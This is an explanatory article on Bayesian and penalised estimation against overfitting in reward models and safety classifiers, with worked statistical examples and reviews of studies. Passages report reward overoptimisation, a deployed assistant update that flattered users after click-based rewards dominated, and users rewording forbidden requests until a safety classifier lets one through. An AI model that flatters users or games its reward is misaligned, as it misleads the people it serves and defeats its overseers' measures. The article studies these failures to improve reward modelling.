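# Bayesian and penalised estimation against overfitting in reward models and classifiers

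## How reward models and safety classifiers are fitted, and how they overfit

A reward model is a neural network that gives a language model's response a numerical score, meant to reflect how good people would judge the response to be. A safety classifier is a network that estimates the probability that a piece of text is harmful. Developers use reward models to tune a chat assistant's behaviour, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and classifiers to catch dangerous requests and answers. Both kinds of model learn from labels supplied by people or other AI systems. Labels cost money, many are doubtful, and the network has far more adjustable parameters than labels. It can therefore overfit, which means learning patterns that hold in the training sample but fail on new data, whether the new data come from the same source or a shifted one.

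Statistics has two long-standing remedies for overfitting. Penalised maximum likelihood picks the single parameter setting that best fits the labels after a deduction for extreme values. Bayesian estimation starts with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings that the modeller states before looking at the labels. It then updates the prior using the labels and predicts with an average over all the settings that remain plausible. It is hard to tell whether Bayesian estimation protects better than a penalty, because Bayesian methods usually change several things at once.

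### Two models, one likelihood

To train a reward model, developers collect comparisons: a judge reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, links the picks to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The loss on one comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and minimising its average over the dataset is the same as maximising the likelihood of the judges' picks. In the usual design, described in Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling*, the score comes from a pretrained language model with a small linear layer on top. That layer takes the network's final hidden state, a long list of numbers computed from the text, and returns one number. The score is w·φ(x,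 y), where φ(x, y) is the hidden state for prompt x and response y, and w is the layer's weights.

A safety classifier learns from single texts, each labelled t = 1 if harmful and t = 0 if harmless. Its probability of harm is p = σ(w·φ(x) + b), where b is a constant, and its logistic loss is −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p).

The two problems turn out to be one. For a comparison, let z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B), and let t = 1 if the judge picked A. Then w·z is the gap between the scores, and the Bradley-Terry loss is the logistic loss on z. For a classifier, let z be φ(x) with a 1 appended to carry the constant b. In both cases

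P(t = 1 | z, w) = σ(w·z),

which is logistic regression on learned features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes reward-model training in just these terms, and *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) had already set up its models that way. Some reward models are classifiers outright. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that developers can train them on toxicity or factuality labels for single texts.

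Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a reward model's scores, because a constant added to both responses' scores cancels, whereas a classifier needs its constant b to decide what counts as harmful. Developers usually train the whole network, so φ changes along with w. The likelihood keeps the same form, but results that depend on linearity, such as the existence of a single best fit, are no longer guaranteed.

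Much of the trouble arises because this likelihood keeps rewarding larger weights once some w puts every training example on the correct side. The gradient of the loss on one example is (σ(w·z) − t)z, the prediction error times the features, and the error is never exactly zero at any finite w. Each doubling of a w that separates the examples lowers the loss further, so no finite w gives the best fit. Such a w nearly always exists when there are more features than examples. If training continues, it then drives every prediction towards certainty, including the predictions on mislabelled examples. Practitioners commonly stop after one pass through the data for this reason, as Lambert notes.

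### Three failures

The simplest form of overfitting is fitting label noise. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give a small example. Response A has true reward 1, and responses B and C have true reward 0. The dataset compares A with B a thousand times and A with C once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the likelihood is highest when C's score is infinitely far above A's, so a single label puts a response with zero reward at the top of the ranking. If A wins, the order is correct, but the estimated gap is still infinite when the true gap is 1. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the estimate converges to the true rewards as the number of comparisons grows, if the comparison frequencies stay fixed. The problem is therefore in pairs with few comparisons, which make up almost all of a large dataset of varied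 prompts.

It is hard to say how many labels are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% of HelpSteer and 6.09% of UltraFeedback, but 38.97% of HH-RLHF and 47.77% of SHP. These flags are not confirmed errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges will often pick the lower-scoring of two close responses, so rates near one half probably reflect close calls as much as mistakes.

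Pan and colleagues and *CleanRM* (2026) both argue that noise of this kind forces a reward model to memorise errors. They split the expected loss at an input x into (1 − ρ) times the loss on the true label plus ρ times the loss on the wrong one, where ρ is the chance that the label at x is wrong. Their conclusion does not seem to follow from this, because for logistic loss the prediction that minimises the sum gives the true label probability 1 − ρ. Noise of 20% therefore lowers confidence to 0.8 but does not change the ranking, which reverses only when noise exceeds 50%. Memorisation also requires a network flexible enough to fit each label separately, and too few nearby labels to outweigh a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results consistent with this. With 25% of training labels randomly corrupted, accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, fell only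 from 0.843 to 0.804.

Relying on a spurious feature is different because the pattern in the training data is real. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but is not what the label is meant to measure. For example, toxicity classifiers trained on online comments can learn to treat the mention of a demographic group as a sign of toxicity, because the two often occur together in those comments.

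For reward models, the most direct recent evidence comes from Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, with each comparison included in 20 training runs and left out of 5. They then measured how much training on a comparison raised the probability the model gave to the human's choice. In PRISM, a dataset of responses from 21 language models, the identity of the model that wrote a response was among the strongest predictors of this rise. On unseen comparisons, the reward models favoured long and compliant answers. Where people had preferred the shorter answer, the reward models tended to get the comparison right only after training on it. These are associations rather than causal estimates, as Verhoeven and colleagues stress, and five held-out runs per comparison is few. The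 features are still useful, because the language models whose style earned high scores were on the whole the ones people preferred, but a response can have that style and still be poor.

More labels from the same source would fix the noise problem in Zhu's example, but they would not remove a length bias, because the model would only estimate that bias more precisely.

The third failure is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors with equally good held-out performance. Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and number of citations, and in every training comparison the more accurate response also has more citations, by the same amount, so that the two entries of z are always equal. The likelihood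 then depends only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) fit the training data equally well and give the same predictions on new data in which the two entries are equal. But if A is more accurate and B has more citations, so that z = (1, −1), the three models give probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.5 that A is preferred.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where the best predictor on the training distribution has to use a spurious feature. Their example of structural failure is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. Retraining from a new random seed (the number that fixes the network's random starting values) should reproduce a structural failure, while an underspecified procedure gives a different result each time. This difference matters particularly for Bayesian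 methods, because averaging over equally good fits can reveal where they disagree but not a bias they all share.

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such disagreement by training 25 reward models per task, from five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. The largest models (3 billion parameters) averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest score to different responses more than half the time. This may overstate the disagreement, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. However, a model's top-scored response got higher scores from models that shared its pretraining run than from models that did not, so some of the error must come from pretraining.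 *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) likewise found that ten reward models gave the same response substantially different scores. Constant offsets did not explain the spread, although differences of scale might account for part of it.

### Why held-out accuracy does not settle the matter

The usual check for overfitting is to test the fitted model on labelled data held out from training. This can detect memorised label errors, because they do not help on new examples, but noise in the test labels limits the score that even a perfect model could reach. The check does not detect reliance on a spurious feature, because the feature predicts the held-out labels as well as it predicted the training labels. It also cannot distinguish between underspecified models, which by definition perform equally well on held-out data.

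The way people use reward models makes their errors more harmful. In best-of-n sampling, the language model produces n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward, even if that reward is wrongly high. If a reward model greatly overrates one response in a thousand, the fault will hardly affect held-out test results. But the chance that at least one such response is among the candidates is 1.6% with n = 16 and 63% with n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning searches harder for high scores because it changes the language model itself to make high-scoring responses common. Researchers measure how far either method has moved from the original model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions over responses. For best-of-n, this is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

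Users can run a similar search against a classifier by rewording a forbidden request until one version gets through. Even without an adversary, a classifier's inputs include topics, languages and styles that were rare or missing in training.

Measuring the effect of optimising responses against a reward model requires a standard of truth that can score many thousands of responses, and human judges are too expensive for this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which were used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses against a proxy and scored the results with both models. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and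 Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since rebuilt the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons as well as on the KL divergence.

The set-up cannot reveal a length bias in the gold model, because whatever the gold model rewards counts as true quality. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, which removes label noise. That may be why four passes through their data did no more harm than one, whereas Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on human labels in which the test loss could worsen after a single pass.

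In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert defines overfitting as a gap between two samples of the same task, and overoptimisation as a gap between the measure and the goal. These definitions are sound, but overfitting can still cause overoptimisation. In Zhu's three-response example, the one bad label causes both, since it ruins the loss on new comparisons and makes any optimiser choose response C. Overoptimisation can also happen without overfitting. Lambert recounts the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew after three days because it flattered users so heavily. A reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the other rewards, although offline benchmarks and user trials had looked good. Users may have clicked thumbs-up on flattering responses, in which case the reward model predicted the clicks correctly and a better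 estimate from the same clicks would not have helped.

### The question, in four parts

Fix the labelled examples (zᵢ, tᵢ) and the features. A penalised fit finds the w that maximises Σ log P(tᵢ | zᵢ, w) minus a penalty on w, and predicts with that single ŵ:

P(t = 1 | z) = σ(ŵ·z).

A Bayesian fit forms the posterior p(w | data), proportional to the prior p(w) times the likelihood, and predicts with posterior averaging:

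P(t = 1 | z) = ∫ σ(w·z) p(w | data) dw.

The question is whether the integral predicts better than the single fit, both on new data from the same source and on data from a shifted one. Predictions can be compared by loss, ranking accuracy, or the gold reward of the response that the model selects, and these measures may not give the same result.

Four things can differ between the two procedures, and only one of them is the integral.

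- *Prior information.* A prior can carry knowledge from outside the labels, such as pretrained weights or a known bias towards length. A penalty can carry the same knowledge.
- *Averaging.* This is the integral itself, or some approximation to it such as a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random seeds whose outputs are averaged.
- *Choice of strength.* Someone has to decide how narrow the prior is or how heavy the penalty, and a well-tuned penalty against an untuned prior is not a fair match.
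- *Later use of uncertainty.* Once a model reports how unsure it is, a developer can lower the reward of doubtful responses or send doubtful texts to a human reviewer. The gain from that is separate from any gain in the predictions.

Experiments often change several of these at once. Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, tried ensembles that return the mean score of five reward models and ensembles that return the mean minus the standard deviation. The first kind tests averaging alone, while the second also takes uncertainty into account. If the second kind beats a single reward model, only a comparison with the first can show whether the improvement came from averaging or from subtracting the standard deviation.

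## Penalised likelihood and the prior it implies

A penalised fit and a Bayesian fit can start from the same formula. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior density is

log p(w | data) = log p(data | w) + log p(w) − log p(data).

The last term does not involve w, so the w with the highest posterior density, called the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate, maximises the log-likelihood plus log p(w). This is a penalised maximum likelihood estimate with penalty −log p(w). Conversely, if exp(−penalty) has a finite integral, it is a prior density up to a constant.

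The ridge (squared) penalty, (λ/2)Σwⱼ², corresponds to independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) derives ridge regression this way. The lasso (absolute-value) penalty, λΣ|wⱼ|, corresponds to Laplace priors, which have a sharp peak at zero and density proportional to exp(−λ|wⱼ|). In both cases, a larger λ gives a narrower prior.

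Suppose judges compare responses A and B three times and pick A every time. Let d be the reward difference r(A) − r(B). The log-likelihood is 3 log σ(d), and its slope is 3(1 − σ(d)), which is positive at every finite d. Maximum likelihood therefore sends d to infinity and the predicted probability of A to 1. A standard normal prior on d adds −d to the slope, so the MAP estimate solves 3(1 − σ(d)) = d. The solution is about 0.88, which gives A a probability of 0.71. With a prior standard deviation of 3, the added term is −d/9, the estimate is about 2.35 and the probability is 0.91.

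The narrower of these two priors gives a 3% chance that judges' true preference is more lopsided than 90 to 10, and the wider one gives 46%. Choosing a penalty strength therefore means assuming how likely such strong preferences are.

A Laplace prior with λ = 1 pulls d towards 0 with the same force at every positive d, giving an estimate of d = 0.69 and a probability of 0.67. If λ is 1.5 or more, the pull is at least as strong as the steepest slope of the log-likelihood over positive d, so the estimate is exactly 0. This is why the lasso drops weak features altogether, while the ridge penalty only shrinks them.

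### Training habits that act as penalties

People who train reward models often write no penalty into the loss, but several of their habits have a similar effect.

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. Under plain gradient descent, this is exactly equivalent to a ridge penalty, and so to a Gaussian prior on the weights. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each weight's gradient separately. Its variant AdamW does not apply that rescaling to the decay, so its match with a Gaussian prior is only approximate.

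Early stopping limits how far the weights can move from their starting values. If training in the example starts at d = 0 and climbs the log-likelihood in small steps, then after a training time t (the number of steps times the step size), d satisfies d + e^d = 1 + 3t. This gives d = 1.07 at t = 1, 3.32 at t = 10 and 5.69 at t = 100, so d keeps growing, but slowly. Stopping at t = 0.76 gives d = 0.88, the same value as the standard normal prior gives. This match does not carry over to other data. For thirty picks of A out of thirty, the same stopping time gives about 3.0, while the prior gives 2.4.

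Training for one pass is a form of early stopping in which the learning rate acts like the prior variance. If both are small, n unanimous comparisons give a reward difference of roughly n/2 times the learning rate under one-pass training and n/2 times the prior variance under penalised estimation. One-pass training pulls the estimate towards the starting weights, which for most of the network are the pretrained ones.

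Label smoothing replaces the target 1 with 1 − ε and the target 0 with ε. The loss on a comparison that A won becomes −log σ(d) + εd, so smoothing adds a linear penalty for each comparison. With ε = 0.1, this loss is smallest at d = log 9, or 2.20, which gives A a probability of 0.9. The estimate stays there even if A wins three hundred comparisons out of three hundred, because the penalty grows in proportion to the data. No fixed prior has this effect, because a fixed prior's influence fades as evidence accumulates.

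### Separation and unanimous preferences

Three unanimous picks are a small case of separation, where some w puts every example on the correct side. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, describe separation as surprisingly common in applied work. They warn against the usual remedy of deleting features until a finite estimate exists, because this tends to remove the strongest ones.

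Firth's correction, an established alternative, adds ½ log |I(w)| to the log-likelihood, where I(w) is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the log-likelihood is expected to curve at w. For n comparisons of the same two responses, the Fisher information is nσ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so up to a constant the correction adds ½ log σ(d) + ½ log(1 − σ(d)). This is equivalent to adding half a win and half a loss to the data. Three wins out of three become 3.5 out of 4, which gives a probability of 0.875 and a difference d of 1.95. The penalty corresponds to a Jeffreys prior, a default prior built from the Fisher information.

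Gelman and colleagues preferred a prior that a user can interpret directly. They observed that a typical change in an input rarely shifts the log-odds by more than 5, which would take a probability from 0.01 to 0.5. They therefore recommended giving each coefficient a Cauchy prior with scale 2.5. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, with much heavier tails than a Gaussian. In cross-validation on a collection of datasets, the Cauchy family predicted better than Gaussian and Laplace priors. They suspected that real coefficients are mostly small with an occasional large one, as the Cauchy prior assumes.

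In the example, placing this prior on d gives a MAP difference of 1.91, close to Firth's. But the likelihood approaches 1 as d grows, so the posterior density falls only as fast as 1/d², and the posterior mean of d is infinite. A prior can therefore give a sensible MAP estimate of a parameter but be too weak to make its posterior mean finite. The mean of the predicted probability is still finite, because a probability cannot exceed 1. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) also focuses on separation.

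Unanimous labels matter more when developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). A coefficient τ is supposed to keep the tuned model close to a reference model π_ref, usually the model before tuning. The best policy under this objective gives response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ), where r is the reward that the comparisons imply. If A and B are equally likely under the reference model, τ = 1, and A's reward exceeds B's by d, then B's probability is 0.29 when d is 0.88 and 0.09 when d is 2.35. If d is infinite, B's probability is zero for every value of τ.

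Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified this failure in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They point out that a few comparisons can easily be unanimous when the true preference is 0.8, and with three comparisons the chance is 51%. To prevent the failure, they replace the log-odds of the preference with the preference probability, which is bounded. In the example, B would then keep a probability of 0.38 even if the preference for A were certain.

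Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also offer a reason why the older procedure, with its separate reward model, suffers less. In practice, regularisation keeps the fitted reward differences finite even when the labels are unanimous, so τ still has an effect. They proposed this to explain what practitioners observe, but did not test it by switching the regularisation off. If it is right, much of the protection in ordinary reward modelling comes from regularisation practices like those above.

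### The MAP estimate depends on the scale

A penalty and a prior are equivalent only on a fixed parameter scale. With a uniform prior on p, the probability that judges prefer A, the posterior density after three picks of A is 4p³. This density is highest at p = 1, so the MAP estimate is 1.0, the same as the maximum likelihood estimate.

We can also describe the same prior and data in terms of the log-odds d. Changing the scale preserves the probability in each interval but changes the interval's width, so the density must be multiplied by dp/dd = p(1 − p). The posterior density for d is therefore proportional to p⁴(1 − p), which has its maximum at p = 0.8. The MAP estimate has moved from 1.0 to 0.8, although the beliefs and data are the same. The posterior mean of p is ∫ p · 4p³ dp = 0.8 on either scale, because an average weights intervals by their probability, which the change of scale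 preserves.

A penalised estimate does not have this problem if each model keeps the same penalty whichever parameter describes it. In the example, the penalty d²/2 gives 0.71 whether the programmer stores d or p. Only the prior that one reads into the penalty changes with the parameter. Maximum likelihood, which has no penalty, corresponds to a uniform prior on p, and equally to a flat prior on d, which concentrates near p = 0 and p = 1. A penalty therefore does not seem to commit its user to one particular belief.

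What a prior implies also depends on the units of the inputs. In Gelman and colleagues' example of a regression on age, the same prior on the coefficient means different things in years and in months. They therefore rescale inputs before applying their default prior, giving non-binary inputs a standard deviation of 0.5. The hidden state of a language model has no natural units. Halving every entry of φ and doubling every weight in w leaves the rewards unchanged but quadruples the ridge penalty. A λ copied from one reward model to another may therefore impose a much stronger or weaker prior.

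### Posterior means that are also penalised fits

It is tempting to conclude that penalties give modes and Bayesians use means, so that the two camps compute different kinds of thing. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, showed that this is wrong in an important case. Suppose someone observes y, an unknown x plus Gaussian noise with variance t. For any prior on x, the posterior mean minimises

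(y − x)² / (2t) + φ(x)

for some penalty φ. In general φ is not minus the log of the prior.

Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, works through a case that makes this concrete. Let x be −1 or 1 with equal probability. The most probable value is always −1 or 1. The posterior mean is tanh(y/t), which lies between them, and it minimises the expression above with

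φ(x) = ½[(1 + x) log(1 + x) + (1 − x) log(1 − x)] − x²/(2t).

This penalty is finite everywhere between −1 and 1, where the prior places no probability, so reading it as minus a log prior would attribute to the statistician a belief they reject. In the preference example, the penalty also differs from minus the log prior. The posterior mean of 0.8 maximises 3 log p + log p + log(1 − p), so it is a penalised fit with penalty −log p − log(1 − p), although the prior was uniform.

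*Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?* (Gribonval and Machart, 2013) later extended the theorem to observations that are linear mixtures of several unknowns. *On Bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) extended it to a variant of Poisson noise, and gave explicit counterexamples to the belief that every penalised least-squares fit is a MAP estimate under Gaussian noise. A related equivalence holds for variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. For linear regression, *A flexible empirical Bayes approach to multiple linear regression* (2022) shows that the variational objective becomes squared error at the approximate posterior's mean plus a penalty.

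One cannot tell from an estimator's form whether it is a posterior mode or a posterior mean, so the two camps are not opposites at that level. But the equivalence is of limited practical use. Finding φ generally requires the posterior mean, so the theorem saves no computation. Also, φ usually depends on the noise. Liu proves that if the prior is confined to a bounded region and is not a single point, the same penalty cannot give the posterior mean at two different noise variances. Averaging n measurements divides the noise variance by n, so a Bayesian with such a prior would need a new penalty as data accumulate, whereas a MAP estimate keeps its penalty. Gaussian priors are an exception, as is the uniform prior in the preference example, whose penalty works for any number of comparisons.

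Reusing a penalty at a different noise level may do little harm in practice. In Liu's two-valued example, where x has variance 1, the penalty matched to noise variance 2 raised the mean squared error at variance 3 by only 0.0026, and a compromise penalty raised it by about 0.0006 at both variances. These theorems all concern estimates of an unknown quantity, but a classifier has to predict labels for new inputs, and averaging over w can give predictions that no single w reproduces.

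### Setting the strength

Everything so far takes λ as given, and the example has shown how much depends on it. There are three common ways to choose it. Cross-validation fits the model on part of the data for each candidate λ, tests it on the rest, and keeps the λ that predicts best. Marginal likelihood maximisation picks the λ that maximises p(data | λ) = ∫ p(data | w) p(w | λ) dw, the likelihood averaged over the prior, which is also called the evidence. A fully Bayesian treatment puts a prior on λ and averages over λ.

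When all three comparisons favour A, the two methods that pick a single λ, marginal likelihood and leave-one-out cross-validation, both remove the penalty entirely. Let s = 1/√λ be the prior standard deviation of d. The marginal likelihood of three picks of A is 0.125 when s is close to 0, 0.19 at s = 1 and 0.33 at s = 3, and it approaches 0.5 as s grows without limit. Cross-validation removes the penalty because the omitted pick always agrees with the other two, so a larger d always predicts it better. A prior on s avoids this, but only by adding outside information. The marginal likelihood varies by a factor of at most four over all values of s, so the posterior for s stays fairly close to the modeller's prior.

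Real datasets contain many pairs of responses that share one penalty. When judges disagree on some of these pairs, their disagreement provides evidence against extreme rewards, which three unanimous picks do not. With enough data, the choice of method may hardly matter. In *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, Van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025) found that marginal likelihood and tenfold cross-validation gave very similar results for ridge regression on continuous outcomes. None of these methods optimises for performance on shifted data when applied to the training labels alone.

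### Shrinkage in small samples

Medical statisticians have studied the small-sample problem most closely, because they often fit risk models to a few hundred patients. In *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020) simulated 60 scenarios with 1,000 datasets each. They varied the number of predictors (five or ten), the correlation between predictors, the outcome rate and the number of events per predictor (3 to 50). A third of the scenarios included some useless predictors, and samples ranged from 30 to 5,000 patients. They compared maximum likelihood with ridge, lasso, Firth's correction and several other methods, and tested every fitted model on a million simulated patients.

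Van Calster and colleagues mainly measured the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means that the predicted risks have the right spread, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, as expected from an overfitted model. Shrinkage brought the slope closer to 1 on average, but for most methods the slope varied more between datasets than it did under maximum likelihood. The amount of shrinkage a method applied was also typically negatively correlated with the amount the dataset needed. The only exception was Firth's correction, which has no strength to tune. It applied little shrinkage, but its slope also varied little. The baseline was somewhat better than plain maximum likelihood, because they substituted Firth's correction whenever the data appeared to be separated.

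The formula for likelihood-based shrinkage, one of the methods, suggests why the correlation is negative. It multiplies all coefficients by (χ² − k)/χ², where k is the number of predictors and χ² measures how much they improve the fit. With five predictors, χ² = 10 gives a factor of 0.5 and χ² = 20 gives 0.75. When chance makes the predictors look stronger in a sample than they are, the coefficients are too large and need more shrinkage, but χ² is also too high, so they get less. The three unanimous picks are an extreme case, in which every tuning method chooses no penalty for the data that most need one.

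Van Calster and colleagues revisited a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer in which shrinkage would have made the opposite error. Its developers had considered 52 parameters and fitted the model to 754 patients. With only 3.7 events per parameter, one would expect overfitting, but the calibration slope on 312 new patients was 1.09. Applying the shrinkage factor of 0.89 would have moved the slope to 1.22, further from the target of 1. The validation sample was small, so part of this may be noise.

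Better tuning can help only to a limited extent. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) used an oracle that knew the true event probabilities to choose λ, and the best λ still varied substantially between small datasets. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, likewise stress that developers estimate the penalty from the same limited data as the rest of the model. However, *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* reports better prediction models from altered tuning procedures.

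These results apply only partly to reward models. A poor calibration slope makes a classifier's threshold unreliable, but multiplying all rewards by the same positive factor never changes which of n responses scores highest. A ridge penalty can change the ranking, because it shrinks some directions more than others. Some form of penalty is also unavoidable with thousands of features in the hidden state, whereas it was optional with ten predictors.

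Van de Wiel and colleagues compared Bayesian and penalised fits using a blood pressure study of 21,570 people. They drew 400 training sets at each of several sizes and treated the fit to everyone as the truth. When all variables shared one penalty strength, ridge and its Bayesian counterpart had nearly the same prediction error. Using information about the predictors made a larger difference. Giving age, sex and body mass index a separate penalty from the other 14 variables cut ridge's error by 16% at 100 people per sample, and the Bayesian version of that model did about equally well. The Bayesian version gave better estimates of uncertainty. Its 95% intervals were about 17% wider than those of the penalised version and contained the true value 95% of the time, compared with 88%.

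The logistic regression simulations used 50 training sets of 100 cases with five predictors at each of three signal strengths. The Bayesian model gave each coefficient its own prior width, with a half-Cauchy prior on that width. It predicted better and was better calibrated than Firth's correction when the signal was weak, and did about as well when the signal was moderate or strong. Ridge with a prior variance fixed at 0.5, without tuning, also generally predicted somewhat better than Firth's correction, but it shrank the coefficients too much when the signal was strong. The differences between methods were smaller with 500 cases. Unlike the fixed ridge penalty, the Bayesian model averages over the posterior and lets the penalty strength vary by coefficient, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of the two helped.

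## Averaging over the posterior

We can isolate the effect of averaging by keeping the data and the prior fixed and changing only the prediction rule, from σ(ŵ·z) to the average of σ(w·z) over the posterior. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive probability.

In the example of three comparisons that all favour A, the likelihood of a reward difference d is σ(d)³. The predictive probability that A also wins a fourth comparison is therefore

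∫ σ(d)⁴ p(d) dd / ∫ σ(d)³ p(d) dd.

The table compares this with the MAP prediction under three Gaussian priors with mean 0.

| Prior standard deviation of d | MAP prediction | Averaged prediction | Expected saving in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.007 |

The last column assumes that the prior is right. If the averaged probability is p̄, forecasting q instead raises the expected log loss by p̄ log(p̄/q) + (1 − p̄) log((1 − p̄)/(1 − q)), the KL divergence between the two forecasts. A forecast of 0.5 always has a loss of 0.69, so the reductions from averaging are tiny. The prior reduces the loss far more. Maximum likelihood predicts A with certainty, which has an infinite expected loss, and any of the three priors makes the loss finite even without averaging. Averaging can't make up for a prior that is too wide, because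 the predictions with and without averaging both approach 1 as the prior standard deviation grows.

Averaging gains little when the posterior is narrow. Let m and v be the posterior mean and variance of the log-odds w·z. The second derivative of σ is at most 0.096 in absolute value, so averaging moves the probability away from σ(m) by at most 0.048v. With a Gaussian prior, v cannot exceed the prior variance of w·z, and it falls roughly as 1/n with the number n of informative labels. With the standard normal prior and A picked thirty times out of thirty, the MAP prediction is 0.919 and the averaged prediction is 0.916.

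A reward model has thousands of features, and the labels constrain some combinations of them much less than others. For an input that depends on a poorly constrained combination, v stays close to its prior value however large the dataset is. If averaging matters in practice, it should matter most for inputs like these.

### A formula for the averaged probability

The average of σ over a Gaussian has no closed form. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, gave a simple approximation:

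P(t = 1 | z, data) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

The derivation replaces σ(u) with Φ(u√(π/8)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor √(π/8) gives the two curves the same slope at zero. The average of Φ over a Gaussian is again Φ with a rescaled argument, and converting back to σ gives the formula. MacKay called this adjustment moderation and reported that it improved a classifier's performance.

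In the example, a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate has m = 0.88 and v = 0.62 under the standard normal prior. The formula gives 0.69, which is correct to two decimals. With a prior standard deviation of 3, m is 2.35 and v is 2.86, and the formula gives 0.83, while the exact answer is 0.89. Most of this error arises because the Gaussian is centred on the posterior's mode, while the posterior's long right tail pulls its mean up to 3.0. With the true mean and variance (3.0 and 3.5), the formula gives 0.88.

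Since the denominator is positive, m and m/√(1 + πv/8) have the same sign. Averaging over a Gaussian posterior therefore never moves a predicted probability across one half. A study that measures only accuracy at that threshold, or how often a reward model picks the right winner in a comparison, should find no difference between a MAP fit and a Gaussian average centred on it.

However, averaging can change the order of the inputs. Suppose a safety classifier gives one text m = 2 and v = 10, and another m = 1.5 and v = 1. The MAP predictions are 0.88 and 0.82, but the averaged ones are 0.71 and 0.78. With a threshold of 0.75, the MAP classifier flags both texts, while the averaged classifier flags only the second.

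This reordering does not happen with rewards. A reward w·φ(x, y) is linear in w, so its posterior mean under a Gaussian centred on ŵ is ŵ·φ(x, y), which is the MAP reward. Best-of-n sampling therefore selects the same response with the mean reward as with the MAP reward. To change the selection, a developer has to use the variance as well, for example by lowering the rewards of responses whose rewards are uncertain.

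### When the prior is right

The case for averaging is clearest when the parameters are drawn from the stated prior. Brown, George and Xu (2008), in *Admissible predictive density estimation*, describe two results that Aitchison published in 1975. An observer sees X, a p-dimensional Gaussian with unknown mean μ, and must state a probability density for a future Gaussian observation Y with the same mean. Both variances are known. The loss is the KL divergence from the true density of Y to the stated one, and the risk at μ is the expected loss when μ is the true mean.

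Aitchison's first result is that, for any proper prior, the posterior predictive density has the lowest risk averaged over that prior. As in the fourth comparison above, this is because, given the data, the expected log loss is lowest when the predicted distribution equals the posterior average. The result holds against every alternative, including penalised fits with perfectly tuned penalties, but because the risk is averaged over the prior, it gives no guarantee if the prior is wrong.

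The other result holds even if the prior is wrong. With a flat prior, the predictive density has lower risk than the maximum likelihood plug-in at every μ. If X is the mean of n observations with the same variance as Y, the plug-in's risk is 1/(2n) per dimension, and the predictive density's risk is ½ log(1 + 1/n). With n = 3 these are 0.167 and 0.144, a reduction of 14%. With n = 100 the reduction is 0.5%.

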